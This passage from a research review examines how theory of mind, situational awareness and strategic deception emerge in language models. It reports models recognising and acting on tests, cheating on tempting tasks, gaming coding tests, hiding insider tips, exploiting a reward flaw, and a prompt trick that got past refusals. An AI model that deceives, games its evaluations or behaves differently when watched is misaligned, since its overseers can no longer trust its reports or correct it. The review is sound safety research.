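One result fits neither explanation well. The model could not reliably say who had first put the object in its place, and usually named the person who had moved it later. Logically, one needs to know who put the wine in the garage to know who will look for it there. But the model did better on questions about belief than on this apparent prerequisite, so a network may not use the component abilities that a person would list.

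### The effect of the word "thinks"

A model's score depends heavily on how the last sentence of the passage begins. In half of the passages, that sentence describes an action, as in "John goes to get the book from the", and in the other half it mentions the character's belief, as in "John thinks the book is in the". Kouwenhoven and colleagues report how often four sizes of OLMo 2 were right at the end of pretraining. One can also calculate from their figures how much more often each model named the original place when the character had not seen the object being moved than when the character had.

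| | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Goes to get", false belief | 25% | 4% | 54% | 83% |
| "Goes to get", true belief | 77% | 100% | 90% | 75% |
| "Thinks", false belief | 29% | 56% | 94% | 98% |
| "Thinks", true belief | 75% | 69% | 19% | 35% |
| Difference made by what the character saw, "goes to get" | 2 points | 4 points | 44 points | 58 points |
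| Difference made by what the character saw, "thinks" | 4 points | 25 points | 13 points | 33 points |

When the wording used "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model named the original place in 81% of the stories in which the character had watched the object move. Most of its high score on false belief stories with that wording came from a habit of treating whatever someone "thinks" as wrong. Testing only those stories would suggest that the model had almost mastered the task.

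The habit plausibly comes from the training text, where people tend to write "she knows" when they agree with a belief and "she thinks" when it is doubtful or mistaken. Trott and colleagues found the same bias in people, about as strong as in the average model. But the models were much less sensitive than people to whether the character had seen the move. Word statistics could therefore explain how people respond to "thinks", but not how well they keep track of what someone has seen.

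Kouwenhoven and colleagues also changed the bias directly. In the version of the 7-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions, they measured how internal activity differed between the two wordings. When they added this difference to the model's activity as it processed stories with "goes to get", it did better on false beliefs and worse on true ones.

This makes the use frequency of theory of mind even harder to define, because passages in which "thinks" reveals the answer hardly count towards it. The results also support the view that onset depends on the test. With "goes to get", sensitivity to what the character saw jumps from 4 to 44 points between 7 and 13 billion parameters, which looks like a skill appearing suddenly. With "thinks", sensitivity is already 25 points in the smaller model and is lower in the larger one.

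Rivière and colleagues found a stranger error. In one story, David stores wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is out. Marta knows where the wine is, but when the last sentence said what she "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model tended to favour the garage. It was also more likely to choose the garage for Marta if David had missed the move. A model might make this error if it detected that some belief in the story was out of date but did not firmly connect that belief to a person. Sahin and colleagues did not examine OLMo 2, so this explanation is only a guess, but it suggests that keeping track of whose belief is wrong could be a separate component that models learn later.

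In the 13-billion-parameter model, post-training on worked examples and preference data brought the largest improvement on false beliefs with "goes to get". Rivière and colleagues consider this condition the most informative because its wording contains no hint.

### Altered stories and newer models

Much of the doubt about theory of mind in language models comes from small changes to familiar stories. In one classic story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes it contains chocolate. In 2023 Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 passed the original but often failed such altered versions. Pi and colleagues later analysed these failures and found that many came from gaps in the models' knowledge of the world, according to *Understanding Large Language Models*. When the story stated that a person can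 see through a transparent bag, models corrected many of their errors. They could apparently represent the belief already but lacked a separate component, the relevant knowledge of the world.

Melanie Sclar and colleagues went further in 2025 with a program that varied who entered, left, spoke and moved things in a story. On the stories it selected as difficult, GPT-4o scored 9% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 0%. Both models date from 2024. Because the stories were selected to make them fail, the scores show how fragile the models' success was, not their average performance. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) tested whether GPT-4o combined a character's beliefs, desires and costs consistently when predicting what the character would do.

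Newer models are considerably more robust. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote a new task for each of Ullman's kinds of alteration, so that models could not have seen them in training. Models trained to reason before answering, including GPT-5, did consistently better when the stories or wording changed. De Haan and colleagues attribute this to finding the right answer more reliably rather than to a new kind of reasoning about minds. Kouwenhoven and colleagues had found that training for reasoning made open models worse at false beliefs with "goes to get", but their test read each answer directly from the probabilities of the next word, so the models could not reason first.

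Working through the steps also helps in games. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models play an employee who can work or shirk against an employer who can inspect or not. GPT-4.1 earned an average of 18.5 points per round, far less than people did. When the researchers had it predict the employer's choice first and based its move on the prediction, it earned 27.8, statistically indistinguishable from people's average. GPT-5 did about as well as people without this help. GPT-4.1 could evidently predict its opponent but failed to use that ability on its own when choosing a move, as one would expect if predicting and choosing are separate components.

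A model can also show its understanding of beliefs by acting on it. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested this by having models plan actions that would give another agent a particular belief. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the false belief tasks, people on about 55%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 47%. Claude 3.5 Haiku failed them all.

In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, Ackerman (2026) makes the widest comparison, testing 28 models released since May 2024. In his game, objects move between containers while players come and go, and one player must then name what a container holds. A right answer earns that player's team a point, but half a point is deducted for giving or requesting information. The model should therefore inform a teammate only if the teammate's belief is wrong.

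Without reasoning, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance at judging what others knew and believed, while the most recent models matched a small group of people. With reasoning, the best models made almost no mistakes. The recent models also seemed to track beliefs instead of matching patterns, because extra changes in what players knew or believed lowered the models' scores, while extra irrelevant events had no consistent effect.

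Performance rose from chance to human level in about a year, which looks like a definite onset. The result cannot show whether model size, training text or post-training caused the rise, and the same is true of the earlier improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

Ackerman's game also tested whether a model could tell that it lacked information itself, for instance because it had left the room before the last object moved. People found this about as easy as judging what others knew. Without writing out their reasoning, no models did notably better than chance, even those that matched people on the other tasks. Scores on this task were also unrelated to scores on the other tasks, which tended to correlate with one another. A model can therefore be good at tracking what others know but unable to track what it knows itself, unless it can write out its reasoning.

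## Situational awareness: one ability or a collection

Situational awareness includes judging one's own knowledge, which Ackerman's game tested, and recognising a test. If a model can have one of these abilities without the other, situational awareness has no single use frequency, and a forecaster would have to treat each ability separately.

### The Situational Awareness Dataset

In 2024 Rudolf Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset, which has more than 13,000 questions in seven categories.

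| What the model has to do | Example |
|---|---|
| Know facts about itself | Say which model it is and who made it |
| Know how it can affect the world | Say which actions are open to a system like itself |
| Predict its own output | Say which word it would write next after a given text |
| Recognise its own text | Pick the passage it wrote from several |
| Tell tests from use | Say whether a prompt came from a benchmark or a real user |
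| Act on self-knowledge | Answer in French if it is a language model, otherwise in English |
| Avoid imitating human text | Give one word a 70% chance and another a 30% chance |

All 16 models tested on the Situational Awareness Dataset beat chance overall. Scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, only partly predicted scores on the dataset. Models post-trained as assistants also did better than their base models on the dataset, but not on general knowledge. An assistant and its base model share a pretraining corpus, so how often something appears in that corpus could not explain the difference.

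The survey *AI Awareness* (2025) puts Claude 3 Opus, the best model at the time, at about two-thirds of the possible score. Telling tests from real use was especially hard, and most models did about as well as guessing. The questions drew on 200 prompts from real ChatGPT users and 200 from three benchmarks. Some of the difficulty came from indirect questions, such as whether developers would probably see a record of a mistake. When asked plainly whether the prompt came from an evaluation, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored well above chance. Whether those models had the ability in 2024 therefore depended on how the researcher asked.

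*AwarenessBench* (2026) tested 18 models, many of them newer, on a broader set of abilities related to awareness. Overall scores ranged from 45.8 to 66.1, and no single ability accounted for most of the differences between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest and was the only model to score above 50 on every cognitive function tested.

### Predicting and recognising one's own output

A model might predict its own behaviour by using something internal that an observer cannot see, or by guessing what a model like it would probably do. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Felix Binder and colleagues tried to distinguish the two. They fine-tuned models to predict properties of their own answers, and these models predicted those properties better than other models with the same information did.

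In a second experiment, researchers trained models to make choices using randomly chosen weights, such as how much price should matter compared with size. The models' reports of their weights correlated at about 0.5 with the weights behind their choices. But the models may have recalled a fact about their preferences stored during training, rather than observed how they made a decision. Other results are evidence against such self-observation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' judgments of whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

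Recognising their own text has proved even harder for models. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked ten models whether they had written particular texts, and most scored below the 90% they would have got by always answering "no". When asked which of the ten had written a text, they did little better than chance. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier study in which models seemed to claim whichever answer they judged best as their own, though other studies found some real recognition.

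A model can react to its own text without being able to identify it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that post-trained models predicted what came next with more certainty when reading their own writing than when reading another model's. This held even when every model wrote as a pirate. The effect could occur without any concept of self, because a model's own text consists of words to which it assigns high probability.

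### Facts learned in one setting and used in another

In out-of-context reasoning, a model uses facts in one setting that it read in another. For example, a model might read a paper about a safety test and later encounter that test. Nothing in the prompt mentions the paper, so the model benefits only if it recalls the paper without being reminded.

*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) proposed out-of-context reasoning as a building block of situational awareness that researchers could measure as models grew. The team fine-tuned base models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, without examples of their answers. One chatbot, Pangolin, was described as answering in German. The team then asked in English how Pangolin would respond to a question, and a model passed if it replied in German. The other six chatbots had different tasks, such as giving the opposite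 of an adjective.

After training on 300 identical copies of each description, GPT-3 got at most 6% of the answers right, compared with 2% without the training, a difference the researchers attribute to noise. After training on 300 different wordings, it got 17% right. In a harder version, one document said that a company called Latent had released Pangolin, another described Pangolin, and the question mentioned only Latent's AI. The best model scored 9%. Larger models generally did better. Even the smallest learned to recite the descriptions, but the models were much worse at acting on them.

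The difference between 6% and 17% is awkward for the frequency view. Each fact appeared about as often in the training text in both cases, but the models could use it only after training on varied wordings. Counting how often a corpus states a fact would miss this. Berglund and colleagues also found that training a model on a sentence saying that a certain man was mayor did not make it more likely to give his name when asked who the mayor was. A useful count would therefore have to consider how a text states a fact as well as how often.

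Another of their experiments shows why the ability matters for safety. They trained models by reinforcement learning to write film reviews, with a reward of up to 1 for a positive tone and an extra 10 for writing in German. The prompt did not mention German. After 500 training steps, models previously trained on text that included descriptions of Pangolin answered in German 88% of the time. Models trained on the same text without those descriptions never found the larger reward. The descriptions had led models to exploit a flaw in the scoring that they did not find by trial and error alone.

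Later experiments extended the design. According to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), models trained only to make risky choices could afterwards describe themselves as risky. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reversed Berglund and colleagues' test. Models were shown a chatbot's answers and had to infer which of the chatbots they had read about was responding. A model would need this kind of inference to recognise itself in a description of a language model.

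### No text describes a model before it exists

Training text includes material for learning theory of mind, since people have always written about other people's beliefs. But a new model's training text was written before the model existed, so it may include journalists' speculation about the model by name but cannot include observations of what the model is like. The model's knowledge of itself must come from text about earlier models, from post-training, or from what it can infer from its current input.

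Berglund and colleagues divide situational awareness into three parts. A model must know how developers build and test models like it, recognise which stage it is in, and know that this applies to itself. They illustrate the last part with an actor who has lost his memory. He reads in a newspaper that a certain actor needs daily medication, but does nothing because he does not realise that he is that actor.

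Knowledge about language models in general has a use frequency like any other knowledge, because it helps a model predict research papers, code and news. It is much less clear which tokens a model would predict better by knowing that it is itself a language model. Berglund and colleagues offer some possibilities, which they call speculative. Suppose developers removed every document that shared its first 2,000 tokens with another. A model that had read about this rule and knew it applied to its own training data could infer that a document matching an earlier one for the first 1,999 tokens must differ at the next. Such cases are extremely rare, and a model might learn the pattern from examples without learning that it is a language model.

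They suggest two other routes. A model may predict text by similar models more easily if it uses its own tendencies as a guide, and this would matter more as more of this text appears on the web. It might also come to represent itself as a language model because this simplifies its picture of the world, even if its predictions don't improve. The frequency view can't account for the second route, because it explains learning by the tokens on which a skill reduces loss.

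The composition view can better explain situational awareness that first appears in post-training. If a model already knows a great deal about language models from pretraining, a little post-training that teaches it to say "I am a language model made by Anthropic" could lead it to apply all that knowledge to itself.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared stages of training in two Olmo 3 models. The internal activity of the base models already differed between benchmark prompts and real users' messages. The difference became clearer after training on worked examples and hardly changed after that. The share of responses with any sign that the model suspected a test also rose. In the 32-billion-parameter model, it went from 0.9% in the base model to 3.4% after training on worked examples, and to 6.1% in the version trained to reason.

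The result for the base models is easy to over-interpret. Distinguishing an exam question from a casual request helps a model predict internet text, because different words follow each. A model can make this distinction without recognizing that it is the one taking the exam.

Reinforcement learning may matter even more than worked examples. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% over its training. It also cites a finding that OpenAI's o3 began to reason about how it was being assessed purely because of reinforcement learning meant to improve its capabilities. Both findings concern what the models say, so the models may have acquired the underlying knowledge earlier.

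### The claim of a power law

Chaudhary and colleagues (September 2025) reported in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* that evaluation awareness follows a power law in model size, across models from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They argue that developers can forecast it from model size alone.

Their method comes from *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), which had applied it to a single model. The researchers gave each model about 200 pairs of prompts, one suggesting a test and the other real use, and averaged the difference in internal activity between the two at each layer. This average difference defines a direction in the model's activity. They then measured how far the model's activity lay along that direction for the 400 test and user prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset.

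The score was the AUROC, the probability that the measure ranks a randomly chosen test prompt and a randomly chosen user prompt in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For each model, Chaudhary and colleagues plotted how far the best layer's AUROC was from 0.5, and this distance tended to grow with model size.

The evidence for a power law, rather than just a rising trend, is weak. The study reports 15 models but names only ten outside the Qwen family. It leaves Qwen out of the main analysis because Qwen's results were anomalous and earlier work had raised concerns that the models had been trained on benchmark data. Of the remaining families, only Gemma 3 had more than two sizes. The figure shows a smoothed trend line, but the study gives no exponent or measure of fit. Changing the template used to format conversations substantially lowered one model's score.

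A power law also cannot hold indefinitely for a score with a maximum. Suppose a score's distance from 0.5 were 0.1 for a model with 1 billion parameters and 0.3 for one with 70 billion. The power law through these points would reach the maximum distance of 0.5 at about 500 billion parameters and predict impossible values beyond that.

In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) repeated the measurement on model families including Qwen, with more sizes per family. He also asked each model directly whether the same prompts came from an evaluation.

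| Model | Parameters | Best AUROC | Depth of best layer (0 = start, 1 = end) | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.71 | 0.33 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 billion | 0.79 | 0.96 | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 0.79 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.69 | 0.56 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 0.75 | 0.02 | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 0.73 | 0.03 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.76 | 0.89 | 77% |
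| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.66 | 0.98 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 0.59 | 0.30 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 0.87 | 0.38 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 0.69 | 0.43 | 52% |

In Gemma 2, both measures fell as the models grew. In Qwen 2.5, the internal signal rose, fell and partly recovered. With 400 prompts, the sampling error in the AUROC is about 0.03, so the drop from 0.79 to 0.69 is probably real. Manek found no sign that Qwen had memorised these prompts. His results do not overturn the trend that Chaudhary and colleagues saw, because he tested different model families, but they show that it does not hold for every family.

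The models' internal signals and their answers also disagree. The Llama model with 1 billion parameters had the strongest internal signal but guessed when asked, although it gave a usable answer only 60% of the time. Heidari and colleagues found a similar gap in six models. The correlation between a model's internal signal for a prompt and any mention of a test in its response stayed below 0.19 in all six, and in four of them a random direction did at least as well as the direction used to measure the signal. Yet pushing a model's activity along the latter direction made it mention tests more often.

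### What a smooth curve can hide

In Qwen and Gemma, the signal was clearest near the end of the network in smaller models and at an earlier layer in the largest ones. Manek suggests that small models may detect surface cues that become separable only after much processing, while larger ones represent the context as a whole early on.

Manek's own measurements suggest that the signal in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen reflects the prompt's vocabulary rather than awareness. A depth of 0.02 in this model is the first of 48 layers, and Manek took each reading before the layer's attention heads had brought in information from other tokens. At the first layer, the reading can therefore reflect only which tokens the prompt contains. Words typical of benchmarks would be enough to produce the signal.

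In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters to classify prompts and explain their answers. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons given concerned format or artificial-looking details, such as multiple-choice options and made-up names. Near 12 billion parameters, this share fell to about 60%, and about 35% of the reasons involved recalling a known benchmark or working out what the prompt was for.

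A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so the researchers also estimated how much each token contributed to the verdict in two models. The most influential 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the total signal in the smaller model, Phi-3 Mini, and about 45% in Phi-3 Medium, as one would expect if Phi-3 Medium relied more on the prompt as a whole. In a third test, the researchers rewrote prompts to remove telltale features, and the results were less consistent. The rewriting changed Phi-3 Mini's verdict in 59.5% of cases and Gemma 3 12B's in 40.5%, but it changed the verdict of the tiny Gemma 3 1B in 46.5%, slightly less often than Phi-3 Medium's.

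If this shift is real, a smooth curve could easily conceal it. Suppose that a model can recognise a test either by its format or by its context, and that success at one is independent of success at the other. The figures here are invented:

| Model | Recognises by format | Recognises by context | Recognises by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Medium | 45% | 20% | 56% |
| Large | 40% | 40% | 64% |
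| Very large | 35% | 60% | 74% |

The last column alone looks like one ability that improves steadily. A developer who removed all format cues from the tests would see a different ability rise from nothing to 60%. The two abilities probably have different use frequencies, because exams and quizzes are common in web text while accounts of how developers test language models are much rarer. A forecast fitted to the combined curve would be little help in predicting when a model will recognise a carefully disguised test, which is the case that matters most for deception.

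### How often leading models recognise tests

Li and colleagues measured the ability in 12 models by giving them 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and the rest from real use. Each model answered several questions about whether a transcript came from a test. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model in each company's family did best.

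These scores depend partly on which model produced the transcript, which explained 11% of the variation in the judges' answers. Every judge found transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 more like real use than those from other models. Li and colleagues corrected for some of this effect. The task also requires no self-knowledge, since a person could sort the same transcripts. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking a model afterwards does not reveal whether it recognised the test while it was responding.

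System cards, the reports developers publish with new models, address that question more directly. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Its report on Claude Mythos 5 described rates of evaluation awareness as "significant, and not always verbalized". Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess the alignment of an Anthropic model because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results would not be reliable.

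According to cheema, the 43% figure for Mythos 5.2 in November counts only transcripts that a judge scored 6 or more on a scale of 1 to 10. Those scores require a link between the model's awareness of the test and something it chose to do. A transcript in which the model recognised the test but acted no differently should score lower, so the figure is not the share of tests that the model recognised. It combines recognising a test with acting on that knowledge, which Laine and colleagues had put in separate categories.

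Models can differ greatly in the second of these, as Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 did when peralice told both that they were in a benchmark. Across a larger set of tasks designed to tempt models into cheating, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. But Fable 5.2 cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws. It may have recognised the tasks designed to tempt it as tests, in which case its low cheating rate reflected situational awareness as much as honesty.

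## Strategic misrepresentation: what the ability consists of

A model that recognises a test can mislead its testers only if it can also work out what to tell them. It is unclear whether this takes a further skill. The boat seller tracked the buyer's beliefs, understood his own position, planned ahead and wanted the sale. If those four things were enough, strategic misrepresentation has no use frequency of its own, and a forecaster should look at the use frequencies of its parts. If deceiving people also takes a skill that the other abilities do not provide, that skill could have its own place in the order of learning.

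### Liars, lie-catchers and simulated senders

Research on people gives some support to both answers. In the group game that *Deceptively simple* describes, players who lied well also tended to be good at detecting lies, and their skill at lying was unrelated to IQ or self-reported emotional intelligence. The researchers suggest that people have a "deception-general" ability. This is the best evidence that deception is a skill in itself, although good liars and good lie-catchers could also just share a component of it, such as a good sense of what the other person is thinking.

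The review *Deceptive behaviour in autism* includes an experiment that deliberately changed one component of the ability. Autistic children and adolescents trained in theory of mind became significantly better at deceiving an opponent in a game than those without the training, as the composition view predicts. But in another study in the review, six of 14 autistic participants passed a deception task, and only two of those six could correctly predict where their opponent would then look. Some people can apparently use a trick that works without being able to say what it makes the other person believe.

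*(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* describes a simulation in which belief tracking, planning and a goal were enough to produce deception, without any examples of lying to learn from. A sender makes offers to a receiver, which tries to infer whether the sender is following a strategy or choosing at random. The receiver rejects some offers from a strategic sender to get better ones, but not from a random sender. The researchers gave one sender a model of the receiver's reasoning and the goal of maximising its own reward. That sender began by making random-looking offers, so the receiver wrongly inferred that it was choosing at random and stopped holding out for better offers. However, the researchers had built the belief tracking into the agent and connected it to the planning, whereas a language model would have to learn to track beliefs and use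 them in planning.

### A hierarchy of capabilities

The survey *AI Deception* arranges the nine abilities it lists in a hierarchy, in which base capabilities support high-level ones. Self-knowledge, a model of the world and theory of mind combine into situational awareness, which lets a system notice an opportunity to deceive. The system then uses long-term planning to generate possible courses of action, strategic reasoning to compare them, and goal-directedness to stick to the one it chose. It carries out the plan through persuasion and tool use. Even a system with all nine abilities deceives only if it also has an incentive and a trigger, such as a gap in supervision.

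This is the most detailed version of the composition view, but it rests on analysis, not on data about when models acquire each ability. The survey collects studies of separate abilities, mostly in different models, and arranges them according to what an act of deception involves. It does not report an experiment that followed all nine through training to see whether the base capabilities came first. It includes the claim that frontier models have crossed "capability thresholds for strategic deception", but gives no value for any threshold.

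Networks also don't reliably learn the steps of a task in the order an analyst would list them. OLMo 2, for example, was better at predicting where a character would look for an object than at saying who had put it there.

### The burglar and the two rooms

*Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, July 2023) reports the best-known experiments on the ability itself. Hagendorff tested ten models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, on short stories that ended in a choice between two actions. In one story, the model plays someone in a house with a burglar. One room contains something cheap and another something extremely expensive, and only the model's character knows which is which. The burglar asks where the expensive item is, and the model must choose which room to point to, with the goal of stopping him from stealing it. In the other story, the model has to label one of two boxes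 before the burglar arrives. Hagendorff used 120 variants of each story and presented the two options in both orders.

He then added a second layer, in which a friend tells the model that the burglar knows it plans to trick him. A burglar who expects a lie will go to the room the model does not point to, so to protect the expensive item, the model has to deceive him by truthfully pointing to the room that holds it.

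Hagendorff also tested whether the models could predict what a misled or forewarned person would do. The table lists the results for the room story, then the label story.

| | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts where a misled person will look | 99%, 83% | 99%, 98% |
| Predicts where a forewarned person will look | 86%, 94% | 95%, 99% |
| Deceives an unsuspecting burglar | 90%, 98% | 98%, 100% |
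| Deceives a forewarned burglar | 6%, 3% | 12%, 62% |
| Deceives a forewarned burglar after reasoning step by step | 3%, 4% | 70%, 73% |

The older models did about as well as guessing, which would give 50%. GPT-2 XL chose the deceptive action 50% of the time on average, and GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) 63%.

The results for the forewarned burglar are the most informative. ChatGPT and GPT-4 could usually predict what a forewarned person would do, but when they had to choose an action, ChatGPT almost never used these predictions and GPT-4 used them unreliably. GPT-4.1 later had the same problem in the game against an employer.

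ChatGPT's scores of 6% and 3% are also far below chance, so it was not guessing. Hagendorff thinks it mistook the harder task for the easier one. ChatGPT did almost perfectly with an unsuspecting burglar and failed almost every time with a forewarned one, as would a model that had only learned to send a thief to the wrong place. Its high score on the simple task is therefore weak evidence that it was reasoning about the burglar's beliefs. GPT-4's score on the room story rose from 12% to 70% when it wrote out its reasoning, which suggests that it had the component abilities but could not reliably combine them in a single step. Some of its remaining errors had little to do with deception, because the models often lost track of where the items were.

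Across the ten models, scores on the simple deception tasks correlated at 0.61 and 0.67 with scores on the matching false belief tasks. Hagendorff advises caution because there were so few models. With a sample this small, a correlation of 0.61 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.9. Two unrelated abilities would also correlate if newer models were better at both.

### What the prompt supplied

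Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects that Hagendorff's prompts supplied much of the strategy by stating what each room contained, what the burglar knew and what the model's goal was. The boat seller, by contrast, had to notice for himself that the buyer had never seen the hull out of the water. Shkolnikov compares a model in such a test to a person who reads out a misleading script. The listener may well end up with a false belief, but the strategy came from whoever wrote the script.

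He accepts that newer models can do something older ones could not, but he objects to the further claim that a deceptive goal arose in the model. Because the tests supply the beliefs and the goal, they isolate the last step, in which a model uses what it knows about a listener to choose what to say. This is partly an advantage for studying what the ability consists of, but it also means the tests could not detect a model that fails earlier, by overlooking what the listener doesn't know.

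Shkolnikov's own experiments vary what the listener knows. He had two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, play an automated trader that has bought shares after a tip about a merger. A manager, Amy, asks the trader whether it had received non-public information. Gemma's preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher when Amy did not already know about it than when she did, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. Such a difference is expected if the models were deceiving a particular person and not just producing a typical denial. But the effect depended heavily on the question's wording. It was 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen when the question had a positive form, and only 8 points and 1 point when it had a negative one.

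Shkolnikov also compared a prompt that gave the trader a motive with one that also gave it a method. The first gave the trader the objective of preserving its gains, which it would lose if its report named a non-public source. The second added the tactic of attributing the trade to public analysis. Adding the tactic raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. The models may have had difficulty inventing the cover story, or they may have been unwilling to use one until the prompt made clear that someone wanted it. Shkolnikov says the result does not show that models are unable to work out deceptive strategies themselves.

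### Deception rates and model size

In an earlier survey, also called *AI Deception*, Park and colleagues wrote in 2023 that "deception abilities tend to increase with scale". This seems broadly right for ability. In Hoodwinked, a murder game described in *Understanding Large Language Models*, killers controlled by GPT-4 got away with their crimes more often than killers controlled by smaller models. But more capable models do not always deceive more often. In *An Assessment of Model-On-Model Deception* (2024), less capable models were more willing to argue for false statements.

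In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models for deception that no prompt had encouraged. They gave the models lists of facts about who could contact whom and asked whether one person could reach another through the chain. Some lists were missing a link. One score measured whether a model tended to err in one direction, either by inventing links or by overlooking them. The other measured how often a model answered the long question wrongly and then correctly answered a shorter question about the same missing link, which the researchers took as a sign that it had known the truth.

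Among the open models, whose sizes are public, both scores fell as size increased. But the trend was weak, with size accounting for only about a third of the variation (R-squared was about 0.34 for the inconsistent answers and 0.36 for the one-sided errors). The study lists only eight such models, and with so few, chance alone would produce a trend this strong about one time in eight. Apparent deception fell from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 but rose from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1.

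These scores may not measure deception. Inconsistent answers began at chains of about five people in weaker models and 20 in stronger ones, as one would expect if each model started making mistakes when the puzzle became too hard. Shkolnikov also raises this objection, and adds that misleading the user brings the model no benefit in this task. If the objection is right, the chain length at which scores begin to rise measures a model's ability to follow a chain rather than its ability to lie.

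*DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave models a clearer reason to deceive. Each of its 1,532 tasks for AI agents has a neutral version and one that adds pressure, a reward, weak checking or conflicting demands. For example, a tool might report that a file does not exist, and the agent deceives if it then claims to have downloaded the file. In the coding tasks, exploiting the tests to make a program appear to work also counts as deception. Claude Fable 5 judged the results, and on a sample of 100 its verdicts matched those of human volunteers 97% of the time.

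All nine models deceived more in the second version of the tasks, but deception did not consistently rise or fall with capability. The table compares a smaller and a larger model from each of two companies on the second version.

| | Tool use | Coding | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 78% | 44% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 81% | 22% | 99% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 28% | 97% |
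| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 64% | 83% |

On coding tasks, the larger DeepSeek model deceived half as often as the smaller one, while Opus 5 deceived more than twice as often as Haiku 4.5. On tool use, Opus 5 deceived much less than Haiku 4.5. Across all nine models, greater capability was correlated with less deception in tool use and weakly correlated with more deception in coding. When given an inducement, Claude models deceived more than GPT models of similar coding ability. Xu and colleagues suggest that training choices shared within a family may explain part of this difference.

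### Why these rates cannot date the ability

In Hagendorff's experiments, GPT-4's rate of deception changed with the prompt, though its ability to deceive could not have changed. GPT-4 pointed an unsuspecting burglar to the wrong room 98% of the time. When Hagendorff replaced the burglar with an ordinary visitor and removed the reason to mislead him, the rate fell to 0.4%. He then added an opening passage about rivals and unethical strategies, along with a trick to get past the model's refusals, and the rate rose to 60%. Someone who saw only the 0.4% figure would conclude that GPT-4 could not deceive.

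Refusals cause similar problems. When Xu and colleagues increased the number of inducements in the tool-use tasks from one to four, Claude Opus 5's deception rate fell from 59% to 19%, while its explicit refusal rate rose from 24% to 57%. Combining the inducements seems to have made the invitation to deceive more obvious. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than it otherwise would.

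A single false answer can be misleading about which answer a model favours. Language models usually choose each token at random according to the probabilities they have assigned, so a model that favours the truth will sometimes produce a falsehood. Shkolnikov gave models a factual record and a yes-or-no question about it. Where the sampling method left the false answer possible, about one in five sampled answers was false, and in many of those cases the model had rated the true answer as more likely.

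To find out when a model acquires the competence, researchers would have to minimize variation in willingness. They could do this by openly asking the model to deceive someone, then score whether the listener's beliefs move away from the truth. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, developed most of what such a test needs. In one of their four settings, a model that knows a house's real features tries to persuade a buyer to come and see it. After each of the seller's remarks, another model estimates what the buyer believes about each feature. The score, called belief misalignment, is the distance between those beliefs and the facts. It agreed with human judgements of deception better than the measures they compared it with, most of which rate each statement separately. It would also catch the boat seller's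 true remark about last summer, which a check for false statements would miss.

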